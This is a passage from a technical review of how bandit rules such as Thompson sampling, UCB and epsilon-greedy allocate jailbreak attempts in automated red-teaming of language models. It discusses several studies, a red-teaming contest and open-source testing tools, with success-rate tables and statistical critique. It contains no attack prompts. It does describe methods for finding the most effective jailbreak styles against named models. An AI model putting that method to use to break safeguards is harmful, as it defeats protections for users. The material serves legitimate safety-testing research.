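Most of the disagreement comes from how much data the rules had to learn from and whether failures during learning counted. Shukla and colleagues' rules had about 140 results per jailbreak before the test, and their failures while learning did not count. In the October study, Thompson sampling without past data had about ten results per attack, and every request counted. The fair comparison with that study is Shukla and colleagues' test without a learning phase, where Thompson sampling also did much worse.

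The fixed choices also differed. The October ranking seems to have come from the target itself, so it was hard to beat until a defence changed the target. Libertas was the best jailbreak on average across 15 models, but it was nearly useless on gpt-oss-20b. Another experiment by Shukla and colleagues shows how much the source of the past data matters. When EXP3 learned on Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, its choices succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion version, only two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model. After EXP3 learned on Llama-3.1-8B, its choices succeeded 21% of the time on xAI's commercial model Grok. The researchers ran only preliminary tests on Grok, and found that its results varied with the settings and even the time of day.

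The studies also define success differently. Shukla and colleagues' main figures allow one attempt per request, like Success@1. Their highest average, 97%, allows five different jailbreaks per request, which is closer to Success@5. The bandit rules' lead over uniform choice was clearest with a single attempt. Similarly, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a six-point difference on the first attempt had disappeared by the fifth. On an easily broken target, a tester who can make five attempts per request gains little from choosing them carefully. With LlamaGuard, however, Thompson sampling's lead over the fixed ranking grew with more attempts, from 2.4 points to 6.4.

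Some newer models are even harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. If every attack on a tester's list has a success rate close to zero, Thompson sampling, round-robin and a fixed ranking will all find almost no successful attacks, and the tester needs a way to produce new ones.

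## Experiments on language models: choosing among attack generators and combinations

A tester with 70 jailbreaks can try each at least once, but this becomes impossible when attacks are built from interchangeable parts. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) had 10,000 attempts to explore about 672 million pairs, formed from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten attack generators, each able to write any number of prompts, and used a bandit rule to choose among them. Learning helped a great deal in the first study but added little in the second once the generators were good.

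### When there are too many arms to try

Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, count a problem as having "many" arms when the number of arms exceeds the square root of the number of attempts. For 300 attempts that threshold is about 17, so even a library of 30 attack families has many arms. Trying every arm once then uses too many attempts. They prove that a tester can do nearly as well as any rule can by picking about 17 families at random and running UCB only on those.

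The proof assumes that arms close to the best possible are fairly common. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best of 17 randomly chosen families succeeds 94% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the best of all 30. But if only one family in the library works on the target, a random sample of 17 will miss it 43% of the time.

The greedy rule does well when good arms are common, because if it abandons a good arm after some bad luck, it soon finds another. In simulations by Bayati and colleagues, a greedy rule on a random subset of arms beat both UCB and Thompson sampling. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a similar advantage over relatively short tests in several other bandit models. *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025), however, found that the greedy rule settled on a worse arm than a newer method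 did in a simulation with 5,000 arms and 10,000 plays.

When there are very many arms, Thompson sampling can keep trying new ones even after it has found a good one. Russo and Van Roy (2018) illustrate this in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* with arms that each give a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the tester has found an arm with a reward of 0.9 and a million others are untried. At least one of the rewards it samples for the untried arms will almost certainly exceed 0.9, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm, and it keeps doing so for as long as the untried arms vastly outnumber the tried ones.

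One remedy is to settle for an arm that is good enough. A tester who stops at the first arm with a reward of at least 0.9 needs ten tries on average, however many arms there are. Another is to use a contextual rule to share results between similar arms, as Zymet and colleagues do.

### Neural Thompson sampling

The requests and tactics come from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), whose researchers collected the tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. Their method, WildTeaming, picks tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a request. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a learning rule. Each attempt takes five steps:

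1. Draw 500 random pairs, each consisting of a request and a tactic.
2. Turn each pair into 20 numbers, ten for the request and ten for the tactic. These are compressed sentence embeddings, like those in Shukla and colleagues' contextual rules.
3. Feed the numbers to a small neural network, which predicts how likely the pair is to succeed. Calculate the uncertainty of that prediction, and draw a random score from a bell curve with that mean and variance.
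4. Give the pair with the highest score to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. The target replies, and a judge labels the reply.
5. Train the network on the results so far. If the pair succeeded, block it from being used again.

The learning rule comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*. The neural versions described earlier draw a whole network at random, while this one keeps a single network and draws only a predicted reward for each candidate. The variance of that draw is

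σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g

where g is a list with one entry for each of the network's 2,201 weights. The entry shows how much the prediction for this pair would change if that weight changed slightly. U is a matrix that records the weights on which earlier predictions depended. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, and each attempt adds ggᵀ for the pair used. To save time, Zymet and colleagues keep only the diagonal of U, which turns the formula into a sum over the weights:

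σ² = Σ λgⱼ² / (λ + sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the sum of gⱼ² over all pairs tried so far. The variance is high for a pair whose prediction depends on weights that mattered little in earlier attempts, which usually means the pair is unlike those already tried.

The constant λ controls exploration. Zymet and colleagues describe it as setting the initial uncertainty, but in the formula it cancels out before the first result, when every sⱼ is zero. It actually determines how fast the uncertainty shrinks. With a single weight and g = 1, the variance after n attempts is λ/(λ + n). If λ is 1, the variance falls to 1/101 after 100 attempts. If λ is 0.01, it gets there after one. A small λ therefore makes the rule trust its predictions sooner and exploit more. (λ also limits how far training can move the weights from their starting values, but this effect fades as results accumulate.)

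Drawing only 500 candidate pairs per attempt loses little if good pairs are reasonably common. If one pair in 100 is very promising, a random sample of 500 will contain about five such pairs, and almost always at least one. Drawing 1,000 or 1,500 brought no measurable improvement.

The 500 candidate pairs are new for each attempt, whereas the subset in Bayati and colleagues' method stays fixed. That makes about five million candidates over 10,000 attempts, out of 672 million, so the same pair rarely comes up twice. Blocking successful pairs can have removed only a few dozen candidates in a whole run. With or without blocking, the rule can't rely on returning to a winning pair, so it has to learn which kinds of request and tactic work.

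Zhang and colleagues prove that the regret of neural Thompson sampling grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, but their proof requires a network whose width grows with at least the sixth power of that number, which for 10,000 attempts is a factor of 10²⁴. Zymet and colleagues used a width of 100. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) also shows that the regret bound can grow in proportion to the number of attempts, in which case it gives no useful guarantee.

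### Ten thousand attempts against random choice

Zymet and colleagues tested an exploring setting (λ = 1) and an exploiting setting (λ = 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models). The table gives the share of 10,000 attempts that succeeded.

| Target | Random pairs | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
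| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

This is one of the best-controlled comparisons with brute force in the field. The random version used the same library, attacker model, judge and filter for off-topic prompts, so the gain comes from learning which pairs to use. Learning added almost nothing to the running time, which was 10 to 12 hours per run with either method. On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting setting produced five times as many successes as the random version.

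However, the rule chose the requests as well as the tactics, and some requests are much easier than others. A rule that learns to pick mostly requests the target barely guards against will have a high success rate even if its tactics are no better than average. Zymet and colleagues found signs of this. The exploiting setting narrowed its range of requests, concentrating particularly on medical and health topics, but hardly narrowed its range of tactics. They infer that the targets guard against certain kinds of request more than certain kinds of tactic. The 45% therefore can't be used to predict how the method would do for a tester who has to cover a fixed list of requests.

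At the random rate on Llama-3-70B, a tester with 300 attempts would see about 26 successes, which is very little data for training the network's 2,201 weights. The targets also date from 2023 and 2024. On the 2026 models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, the network might have no successes to learn from.

### More successes, fewer kinds

The exploiting setting's 4,500 successes against Llama-3-70B came from only 1,052 different requests, or about four successes per request. Random choice had 876 successes from 864 requests. The exploiting setting therefore had about five times as many successes as random choice but found only 22% more requests that the target would answer. The exploring setting found more, with 1,321 requests from 1,552 successes.

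| Successes against Llama-3-70B | Random pairs | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The last row shows how similar the embeddings of successful requests are, with higher numbers meaning more alike. The exploring setting's successes were about as varied as those of random choice. Zymet and colleagues tracked the similarity over time on Mistral-7B, where it barely changed under the exploring setting (from 0.152 to 0.158) but rose from 0.147 to 0.332 under the exploiting setting. A tester who wants a broad list of weaknesses would do better with the exploring setting, or could stop the exploiting setting early.

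Another way to get more variety is to combine three tactics with each request. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the exploiting setting then succeeded 3,711 times, down from 5,579 with one tactic, but on 2,725 different requests instead of 1,900. It beat the exploring setting with one tactic on both counts. The number of possible combinations rises to about 10¹⁷, which seems to have done little harm because the rule learns about kinds of text and not about individual combinations. (Zymet and colleagues describe the space as holding over 8 trillion combinations, which is the figure for two tactics per request.)

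### What the network needs to learn

The choice of embedding had a large effect. Zymet and colleagues compared SBERT, which is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together and others far apart, with BERT, an older model without this training. The rule learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT. It also learned faster with ten numbers per text instead of 50, because the larger inputs require a network with more than four times as many weights.

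Information about content did not help in Shukla and colleagues' experiment with 70 jailbreaks, where plain Thompson sampling beat every contextual rule. The difference is probably due to the number of arms. A rule can learn about each of 70 arms separately, but with 672 million it has to rely on similarities between them.

Thompson sampling seems to matter less than the embeddings. When Zymet and colleagues replaced its random draws with UCB and kept the network, the success rate on Mistral-7B was about 75%, versus 75% to 78% at the end of the run for two well-chosen settings of Thompson sampling. These figures are higher than the 56.7% in the table mainly because they leave out the early attempts, when the rule was still learning. They did not report a purely greedy rule. Since lower values of λ gave more successes, and the random choice of 500 candidates already adds some exploration,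 such a rule might have done nearly as well.

### Using what one target taught on another

A tester could use fewer attempts on an expensive target by first training the rule on a cheap one. Zymet and colleagues trained it for 10,000 attempts on one model, stopped the learning, and ran it for 5,000 attempts on another.

| Trained on → tested on | Random pairs | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
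| Mistral-7B → Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-70B → Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |

Every transferred rule beat random choice. The exploiting rule trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well on Mistral-7B as one trained there (56.7%), but the rule trained on Mistral-7B had a much lower success rate on Llama-3-70B than the one trained there (25.4% compared with 45.0%). These comparisons slightly favor the transferred rules, because the rules trained on the target used part of their 10,000 attempts to learn. That may be why the transferred exploring rule succeeded more often on Llama-3-70B than the one trained there (18.4% compared with 15.5%).

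Even so, tripling the success rate on a model ten times larger, with no training attempts on it, would be very useful to a tester with a small budget. Both experiments used the same library, attacker and judge, so some of what transferred may be knowledge of which requests are easy or which replies the judge tends to mark as harmful. A tester who used a different judge might gain less.

### The HarmBench comparison

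Zymet and colleagues also report results on HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The requests were fixed and the rule chose only the tactic, so it couldn't raise its success rate by picking easy requests. It succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The next-best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 97.6% and 67.2%, and no other method scored above 25% on Llama-3-70B.

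A request counted as a success if any of up to 150 attempts worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. By the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, an attack with a success rate of p = 1.8% per attempt would reach 93.4% in K = 150 attempts if all requests were equally hard. Random tactics might therefore have scored very well too, but Zymet and colleagues did not include them in this test.

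*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that randomly chosen tactics succeeded on 95.0% of 159 HarmBench requests against Mistral-7B, after an average of 2.37 attempts. Learning which tactics to choose could therefore raise the success rate on that model by at most five percentage points, although it could still reduce the number of attempts needed.

The rivals' scores come from *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which used other attacker models and did not give the rival methods the library of 13,311 tactics. For Llama-3-70B, it gave all the methods the same total number of iterations. The Mistral figures are harder to interpret because requests with no attack already succeeded 46.3% of the time. The same table reports 52.5% for PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, while *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 95.6% for PAIR on Mistral-7B. Differences in the requests and the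 number of attempts can evidently change a score by more than 40 points. The HarmBench result shows that the whole system works well on these two models, but it doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effects of the library, the attacker and the budget.

### Red-Bandit: ten trained generators

Ziakas and colleagues avoid the problem of too many arms by grouping prompts into ten styles, such as slang, role play and historical scenarios. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of Mistral-7B to write attacks in each style, rewarding it when a safety classifier labelled its prompt unsafe. Training did not involve the target model, so the same ten generators can attack any model, and only the bandit rule adapts to the target.

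The rules were UCB and epsilon-greedy, which chose at random 10% of the time. Ziakas and colleagues did not test Thompson sampling, although their method would work with it. The main test used 104 requests from AdvBench. The table gives the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, first with one attempt per request and then with ten. Atoxia, the strongest competing method on most targets, trains a single attack generator in advance and doesn't adapt during the test.

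| Target | Atoxia | Red-Bandit, epsilon-greedy | Red-Bandit, UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.1 / 99.2 | 61.5 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.7 / 92.3 | 71.2 / 100 | 63.5 / 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.3 / 41.4 | 39.4 / 96.2 | 33.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4 / 92.7 | 35.6 / 97.1 | 30.8 / 98.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6 / 88.3 | 31.2 / 94.2 | 24.0 / 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 / 82.4 | 36.6 / 85.6 | 29.8 / 93.3 |

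With one attempt per request, Atoxia won on every target except Llama-2-7B. The bandit had only 104 attempts, or about ten per style. After ten uses of each style, the usual UCB formula with the researchers' setting adds about 96 percentage points to every style's average, which is much larger than most real differences between styles. UCB was therefore still choosing each style about equally often, and epsilon-greedy beat it on five of the six targets.

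With ten attempts per request, Red-Bandit overtook Atoxia in every case. But the experiment did not include a round-robin baseline that tries each of the ten styles once on every request. Trying ten different styles may help even if nothing guides the choice.

The near-perfect scores also depend on a lenient test, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues applied such a test to eight attacks on three small models, the average success rate was 68.3%, compared with 26.8% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the replies were. Red-Bandit's HarmBench results are more informative because they come from a trained classifier. On Llama-2-7B, the epsilon-greedy version succeeded on 69.0% of requests within ten attempts and 83.5% within 20, while the best rival method reached 20.0%. On Qwen-7B, it succeeded on 53.5% within ten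 attempts and 72.5% within 20, while the best rival method reached 73.3%.

### Better choices or better attacks

None of these comparisons shows how much the bandit contributed, because the competing methods used different attack material. Ziakas and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B to measure the bandit's contribution. They tested the generators with and without the special training, and chose styles either uniformly at random or by epsilon-greedy, with one attempt per request.

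| Generators | Random style | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The columns isolate the gain from learning which style to use, and the rows isolate the gain from better attacks. Training alone added 17 points. The bandit added 12 points with untrained generators and about three with trained ones. On 104 requests, that smaller gain is a difference of three successes, which could easily be chance. The table therefore supports Ziakas and colleagues' conclusion that both parts contribute substantially, but for the bandit only when the generators are untrained. Training may have improved the weaker styles the most, which would leave smaller differences for the bandit to exploit.

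### Reading a model's weak points from the bandit's choices

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices can also show which attack styles a model is most vulnerable to, since the bandit favours styles that succeed. With ten attempts per request, epsilon-greedy used hypotheticals for 75.7% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. UCB also used hypotheticals most often, but for only 17.2% of its attacks.

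The two rules favoured different styles on other models. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy chose slang 45.8% of the time, while UCB chose it 7.3% of the time, less than almost any other style. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy favoured uncommon dialects (71.3%) and UCB favoured historical scenarios (34.7%). Epsilon-greedy can settle on a style that happened to succeed early, and then gives each of the others only about 1% of the attempts, which is too few to correct the mistake quickly. A developer who used epsilon-greedy's choices to decide what to repair might work on the wrong weakness.

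For this purpose, round-robin may be the better method. Ten attempts on each of 104 requests make 1,040 attempts, or 104 per style if the tester divides them equally. That would measure every style's success rate with a standard error of at most five points, so the developer could compare the styles directly instead of inferring the comparison from how often a rule selected each one.

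## A red-teaming tournament and tools in use

To choose a rule for dividing its attempts in a red-teaming contest, a team from NOVA University Lisbon tested four rules on the same seven attack types. The team's paper, *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), compares Thompson sampling directly with round-robin, which most of the earlier experiments do not. Thompson sampling scored higher on all three models they tried, and far higher on one. But it did about as well as UCB, and the team entered UCB in the contest.

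### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five university teams built automatic attackers and five others defended AI coding assistants that all started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations of at most five prompts each with every defender. An attack succeeded if an automatic checker found a security flaw in the assistant's Python code, or if a majority of three human experts judged that the assistant had helped with a cyberattack.

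One reason for the limit of 200 conversations was that the experts had to be paid. After the first tournament, the attacking teams said they could not learn enough about each defender from 200 conversations. Amazon then added a probing stage of 200 unscored conversations before each scored stage. The teams could not change their attackers by hand between the two stages, but an attacker could adapt automatically. Amazon also shuffled the defenders' identities each time, so a team could not reuse a ranking of what had worked on a particular defender in the last tournament.

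An attacking team's score against each defender was its success rate multiplied by a diversity score, which was 100% if its successful conversations shared no wording. The diversity score was meant to stop a team from finding one successful attack and repeating it. The team's final score was its average over the five defenders.

### Simulating the contest

The team rehearsed on three models from 2024. Each simulation began with 200 round-robin probes, or 28 to 29 per attack type. The team then used one of the four rules to choose the attack types for 200 more attempts, and counted the successes with its own automatic judges.

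| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

A success rate of 84% over 200 attempts has a standard error of

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of 3.7 points. On Llama and Nova Pro, the three learning rules are within 2.5 points of each other, so these results can't show which is best. Thompson sampling's five-point lead over UCB on Claude is also only about one standard error. The true uncertainty is larger still, because each rule ran once per model and a different set of probes might have led it to different attack types.

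Epsilon-greedy did clearly worse than Thompson sampling on Claude. On Llama it picked an attack type at random 30% of the time. If it did the same on Claude and used the best type otherwise, it would be expected to succeed on about 59% of attempts, which is close to its actual result. This is because the best type succeeded on 72% of attempts on Claude and an equal mix on 29%. Thompson sampling has no fixed share of random choices, so it could stop exploring once one type was well ahead.

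The gain over round-robin is much less certain on Llama than on Claude. Horal and colleagues report 156 successes for round-robin on Llama, but their figures for the seven attack types add up to 164, which would be a success rate of 82%. If the figures for each type are right, Thompson sampling led by only two percentage points. Most of the attack types worked well on Llama, so there was little to gain from choosing among them.

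Thompson sampling's gain on Claude is too large to be chance, but its size is doubtful. The team also tested each attack type separately, and based on the averages of those tests, an equal mix should succeed about 78% of the time on Llama, 77% on Nova Pro and 44% on Claude. The first two figures are close to round-robin's results in the simulation. On Claude, round-robin reached only 29%, which means four of the types did far worse than in the separate tests. With 44% as the baseline, Thompson sampling's gain would be about 27 points instead of 41.5.

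The contest also didn't count the probes against the testing budget, but an ordinary tester would have to. Over all 400 attempts, including probes, Thompson sampling would average about 50% on Claude, compared with 29% for round-robin throughout, so counting the probes halves the gain. A tester could avoid part of this loss by using Thompson sampling from the first attempt, since the method already includes exploration.

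### The cost in breadth

The next table shows how each rule divided its 200 scored attempts on Llama. The second column gives each type's success rate under round-robin.

| Attack type | Success rate | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Coding Exploit | 55% | 29 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Security Events Exploit | 79% | 29 | 9 | 35 | 22 |
| Code Completion | 86% | 28 | 147 | 57 | 121 |
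| Code Translation | 93% | 29 | 11 | 28 | 2 |
| RedTreez | 89% | 28 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Red-DAT | 83% | 29 | 7 | 36 | 27 |
| MRT-Ferret | 89% | 28 | 10 | 27 | 28 |

Thompson sampling used Code Completion 121 times, Code Translation twice and RedTreez never, although under round-robin Code Translation was the most successful type and RedTreez succeeded 89% of the time. Round-robin made 28 or 29 attempts per type, so differences of a few percentage points between the stronger types could easily be luck, and Code Completion may have been as good a choice as any. But a developer who looked only at the scored attempts would not learn that RedTreez worked.

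UCB also used RedTreez less than most types, so RedTreez had probably done badly in the probes. UCB still tried it 13 times and succeeded 11 times. Thompson sampling never went back to it, so it could not correct the low estimate. This is the problem with underrated attack families described earlier, and even 28 attempts per type did not prevent it here.

The concentration was greater on Claude, where Thompson sampling made 198 of its 200 attempts with RedTreez. If one type has 21 successes in 29 probes and another has 14 in 28, Thompson sampling has about a 4% chance of drawing a higher value for the weaker one, and that chance falls further as the stronger type's record grows. UCB made 136 attempts with RedTreez and 63 with Red-DAT and MRT-Ferret, which succeeded about half the time. UCB had 131 successes and Thompson sampling had 141, but 31 of UCB's came from attack types other than RedTreez,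 compared with one of Thompson sampling's.

That may be a good trade-off for a tester who wants a list of weaknesses. But it is less necessary here because the probes already included at least 28 attempts at each type. A tester who keeps those results can report on all seven types, whichever rule they use afterward.

### Why the team used UCB and epsilon-greedy

Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the attack types because it did well on all three models and spread its attempts more widely, even though Thompson sampling had a slightly higher average success rate (80.5% compared with 79% for UCB). They worried that Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy would commit too early to a few types, which might then fail against unknown defenders.

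UCB's breadth came largely from one setting. The team scored each type by its success rate plus

2 × √(ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of attempts and nᵢ is the number with that type. After the probes, this bonus was worth about 86 percentage points for every type, about 41% more than in the standard form of UCB1, which has √2 in place of the 2. A type had to do much worse than the others before UCB abandoned it. This did happen on Claude, where UCB made no scored attempts with three of the seven types. A smaller bonus would have made UCB behave more like Thompson sampling.

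The contest's scoring gave little reason to spread attempts across attack types. In the second tournament, the team used a single type for 127 of its 200 attempts against one defender, and its diversity score was still 94%. Against another defender, it used a much more even mix and its diversity score was 97%. If those diversity scores had applied on Claude, Thompson sampling would have received 70.5 × 0.94 = 66.3 points and UCB 65.5 × 0.97 = 63.5. The diversity penalty is based on wording, and one attack type can produce many differently worded conversations. But in the third tournament, a diversity score of 60% against one defender cut one attacker's score from 19 to 11.4.

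The team added a second layer in which the planner chose a harm category, the kind of malicious request, such as ransomware or spyware. The planner estimated a separate success rate for each of the ten categories within each of the five attack types that used them. That made 50 rates to estimate from fewer than 200 scored attempts, an average of fewer than four per rate.

UCB was unsuitable for so little data. With three results for each of ten categories, the same formula would add a bonus of 213 percentage points to each, more than any possible difference between success rates. In the simulation on Llama, UCB gave every category between 8.7% and 11.6% of the attempts, almost the same as round-robin. Epsilon-greedy shifted sooner towards the categories that had worked. The team chose it because it had the highest overall success rate, at 87.5%. Thompson sampling reached 86.5%, UCB 85% and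 round-robin 84%.

The whole range of 3.5 points is about one standard error of the difference, so the ranking may be due to chance. The rules also favored different categories, with epsilon-greedy giving 24% of its attempts to worms and Thompson sampling giving 27% to ransomware. If the categories were about equally easy, both allocations mostly reflected chance successes early on.

### Results in the tournaments

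Amazon anonymised the leaderboards, but the scores that the team published show where it finished.

| Tournament (2025) | The team's system | Score | Place among five | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four attack types, no planner | 27.83 | 4th | 42.32 |
| 2 | Seven attack types, UCB | 34.93 | 2nd | 36.43 |
| 3 | Revised attacks, UCB and epsilon-greedy | 12.29 | 5th | 55.86 |

The rise in the second tournament can't be credited to UCB alone, because the team added attack types at the same time, Amazon introduced the probing stage, and the defenders had changed. The first tournament is also a poor baseline. Soares (2025), a team member, explains in the dissertation *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak* that the team did not yet distinguish between its attacks and found it hard to tell afterwards what had worked. The team did not run a round-robin version of its system against the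 same defenders in any tournament.

The second tournament shows how well the planner's choices matched the results. Against Defender 3, the planner made 127 attempts with Code Translation, which succeeded 63% of the time. The other two attack types it used succeeded 17% and 26% of the time, so an equal split among the three would have lowered the success rate from 47.5% to about 35%.

Against three of the five defenders, however, the planner did not use the most successful attack type most often. Against Defender 1, it made 111 attempts with Utility Coding Exploit, which succeeded 25% of the time, and only 69 with Code Translation, which succeeded 43.5% of the time. Against Defender 2, it used Code Translation most, which succeeded 16% of the time, although Code Completion and Red-DAT each succeeded more than 28% of the time. This may be because the planner learned from the team's own judges,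 which did not always agree with the contest's scoring.

Horal and colleagues attribute their low score in the third tournament to tougher defenders, but the best attacker faced the same five defenders and scored 55.86, far more than anyone had in the second tournament. The low score may instead reflect which attacks the defenders had learned to resist. Sahai and colleagues report large swings in the rankings and believe that defenders trained on conversations from earlier tournaments, so an attacker that did well in one was more likely to face prepared defenders in the next. Horal's team fell from second place to last and had no successes against one defender. No rule for choosing among attack types can do much if all of them have become weak.

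The team recovered to finish second in the finals, behind Purdue University's PurCL, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. That result is even weaker evidence about the planner, because expert judges decided the final ranking and also considered qualities such as the novelty of the attacks. PurCL also adapted to its targets, but it searched for promising kinds of request with Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that explores combinations of features by changing one feature at a time.

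### AdversaryPilot

AdversaryPilot, an open-source planning tool, is designed around Thompson sampling. It recommends techniques, the tester runs them with another tool and imports the results, and AdversaryPilot updates its estimates before recommending more. Its catalogue of 70 techniques covers attacks on language models, AI agents and other machine-learning systems.

AdversaryPilot ranks attack techniques by combining the usual Thompson sampling draw for each technique with a score for how well it suits the target, according to its *AI Red Team Strategy*. The score has seven parts, including the access the technique needs, its cost, the risk of detection and how much the result would reveal. AdversaryPilot also shares results between related techniques.

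These additions could make the recommendations more useful, but the guarantees for ordinary Thompson sampling no longer apply, and the ranking depends on how much weight each part receives. AdversaryPilot checks this dependence by raising and lowering each weight by 20%, and warns the tester if the ranking changes a lot. A stable ranking can still be bad, because the check does not test whether the recommended attacks succeed more often.

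AdversaryPilot can also start from the results of earlier tests on similar targets. It measures similarity by dividing the number of attributes that two targets share by the number that either has. For example, a chatbot with moderation and one with both moderation and input filtering share two of three attributes, so their similarity is 2/3. But these attributes may not predict well which attacks will work, since even the nearly identical models that Chang and colleagues compared usually had different best templates.

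The guide's example sets a limit of 500 queries, or about seven per technique. With so few results, the starting beliefs and the suitability score will probably influence the choices more than learning does. The guide doesn't compare Thompson sampling with round-robin, a fixed ranking or any other rule, so AdversaryPilot is evidence that someone has built a practical tool around Thompson sampling, but not that the tool finds more weaknesses than it would with another rule.

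### Whether common tools choose adaptively

The open-source scanner garak has more than 190 probes, or individual tests for weaknesses. By default, it tests exhaustively, running the selected probes one at a time (garak's *Managing it*) and in order of name (garak's reference manual). Some probes adapt to the target's replies, but this changes the attack within a probe and does not move attempts from one probe to another.

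Microsoft's PyRIT now has an optional adaptive mode. The developer hannahwestra25 (2026) proposed it in May 2026, in *FEAT text adaptive scenario*, because running every technique on every request wastes money on combinations that reveal little. With ten techniques and 100 requests, the ordinary mode makes 1,000 attempts. The adaptive mode by default makes at most three attempts per request and stops after the first success, so it would make no more than 300.

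PyRIT's adaptive scenarios choose techniques with an epsilon-greedy rule, not Thompson sampling. According to *Adaptive Scenarios*, a page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, the program tries every unused technique first and then picks at random 20% of the time. With ten techniques, the first few requests therefore work much like round-robin. The original proposal also allowed other rules to replace epsilon-greedy, so a tester could add Thompson sampling without rebuilding the rest of the program.

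The page demonstrates the mode on a version of GPT-4o but does not compare it with random choice or equal shares. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* suggests that learning can help in this situation. Its tests also stopped at the first success, but they used Thompson sampling and allowed five attempts per request.

The evidence for promptfoo, another testing tool, is weaker. A comparison table published by AdversaryPilot lists promptfoo and garak as having no planning or adaptive choice of attacks. AdversaryPilot's developer has an interest in that contrast, and the table may be out of date, since its entry for PyRIT omits the epsilon-greedy mode.

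None of this shows that an AI laboratory or a government testing institute divides its own red-teaming budget by Thompson sampling. Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations when *PyRIT* (2024) was published, but that was before the adaptive mode existed, and the newer documentation does not indicate whether the team has adopted it. The neural version of Thompson sampling tested by Zymet and colleagues came from researchers at the bank Capital One, and Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* presents it as a research proposal, not as the bank's regular practice.

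## What the resulting success rates measure

A success rate from adaptive testing depends on both the model and the allocation rule. In the Lisbon team's rehearsals, for example, attacks on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 29% of the time under round-robin and 70.5% of the time under Thompson sampling. To compare two models, or one model before and after a repair, testers have to separate the two influences.

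### One model, two scores

Suppose a tester has two attack families and makes 300 attempts on each of two models. On model X, family A succeeds 40% of the time and family B 5%. On model Y, both succeed 30% of the time. Round-robin makes 150 attempts with each family on each model. On X, Thompson sampling might make 280 attempts with family A and 20 with family B.

| Model | Family A | Family B | Score under round-robin | Score under Thompson sampling |
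|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Y | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

X looks safer than Y under round-robin but less safe under Thompson sampling. Both scores are correct, but round-robin measures the average success rate of the attacks on the list, while Thompson sampling comes closer to measuring the success rate of the most effective one. The round-robin score therefore depends heavily on which attacks are listed. If the tester adds eight attacks that never work, X's score falls from 22.5% to 4.5%. The Thompson sampling score depends more on the budget, because a longer test uses a smaller share of its attempts to learn which attacks work best.

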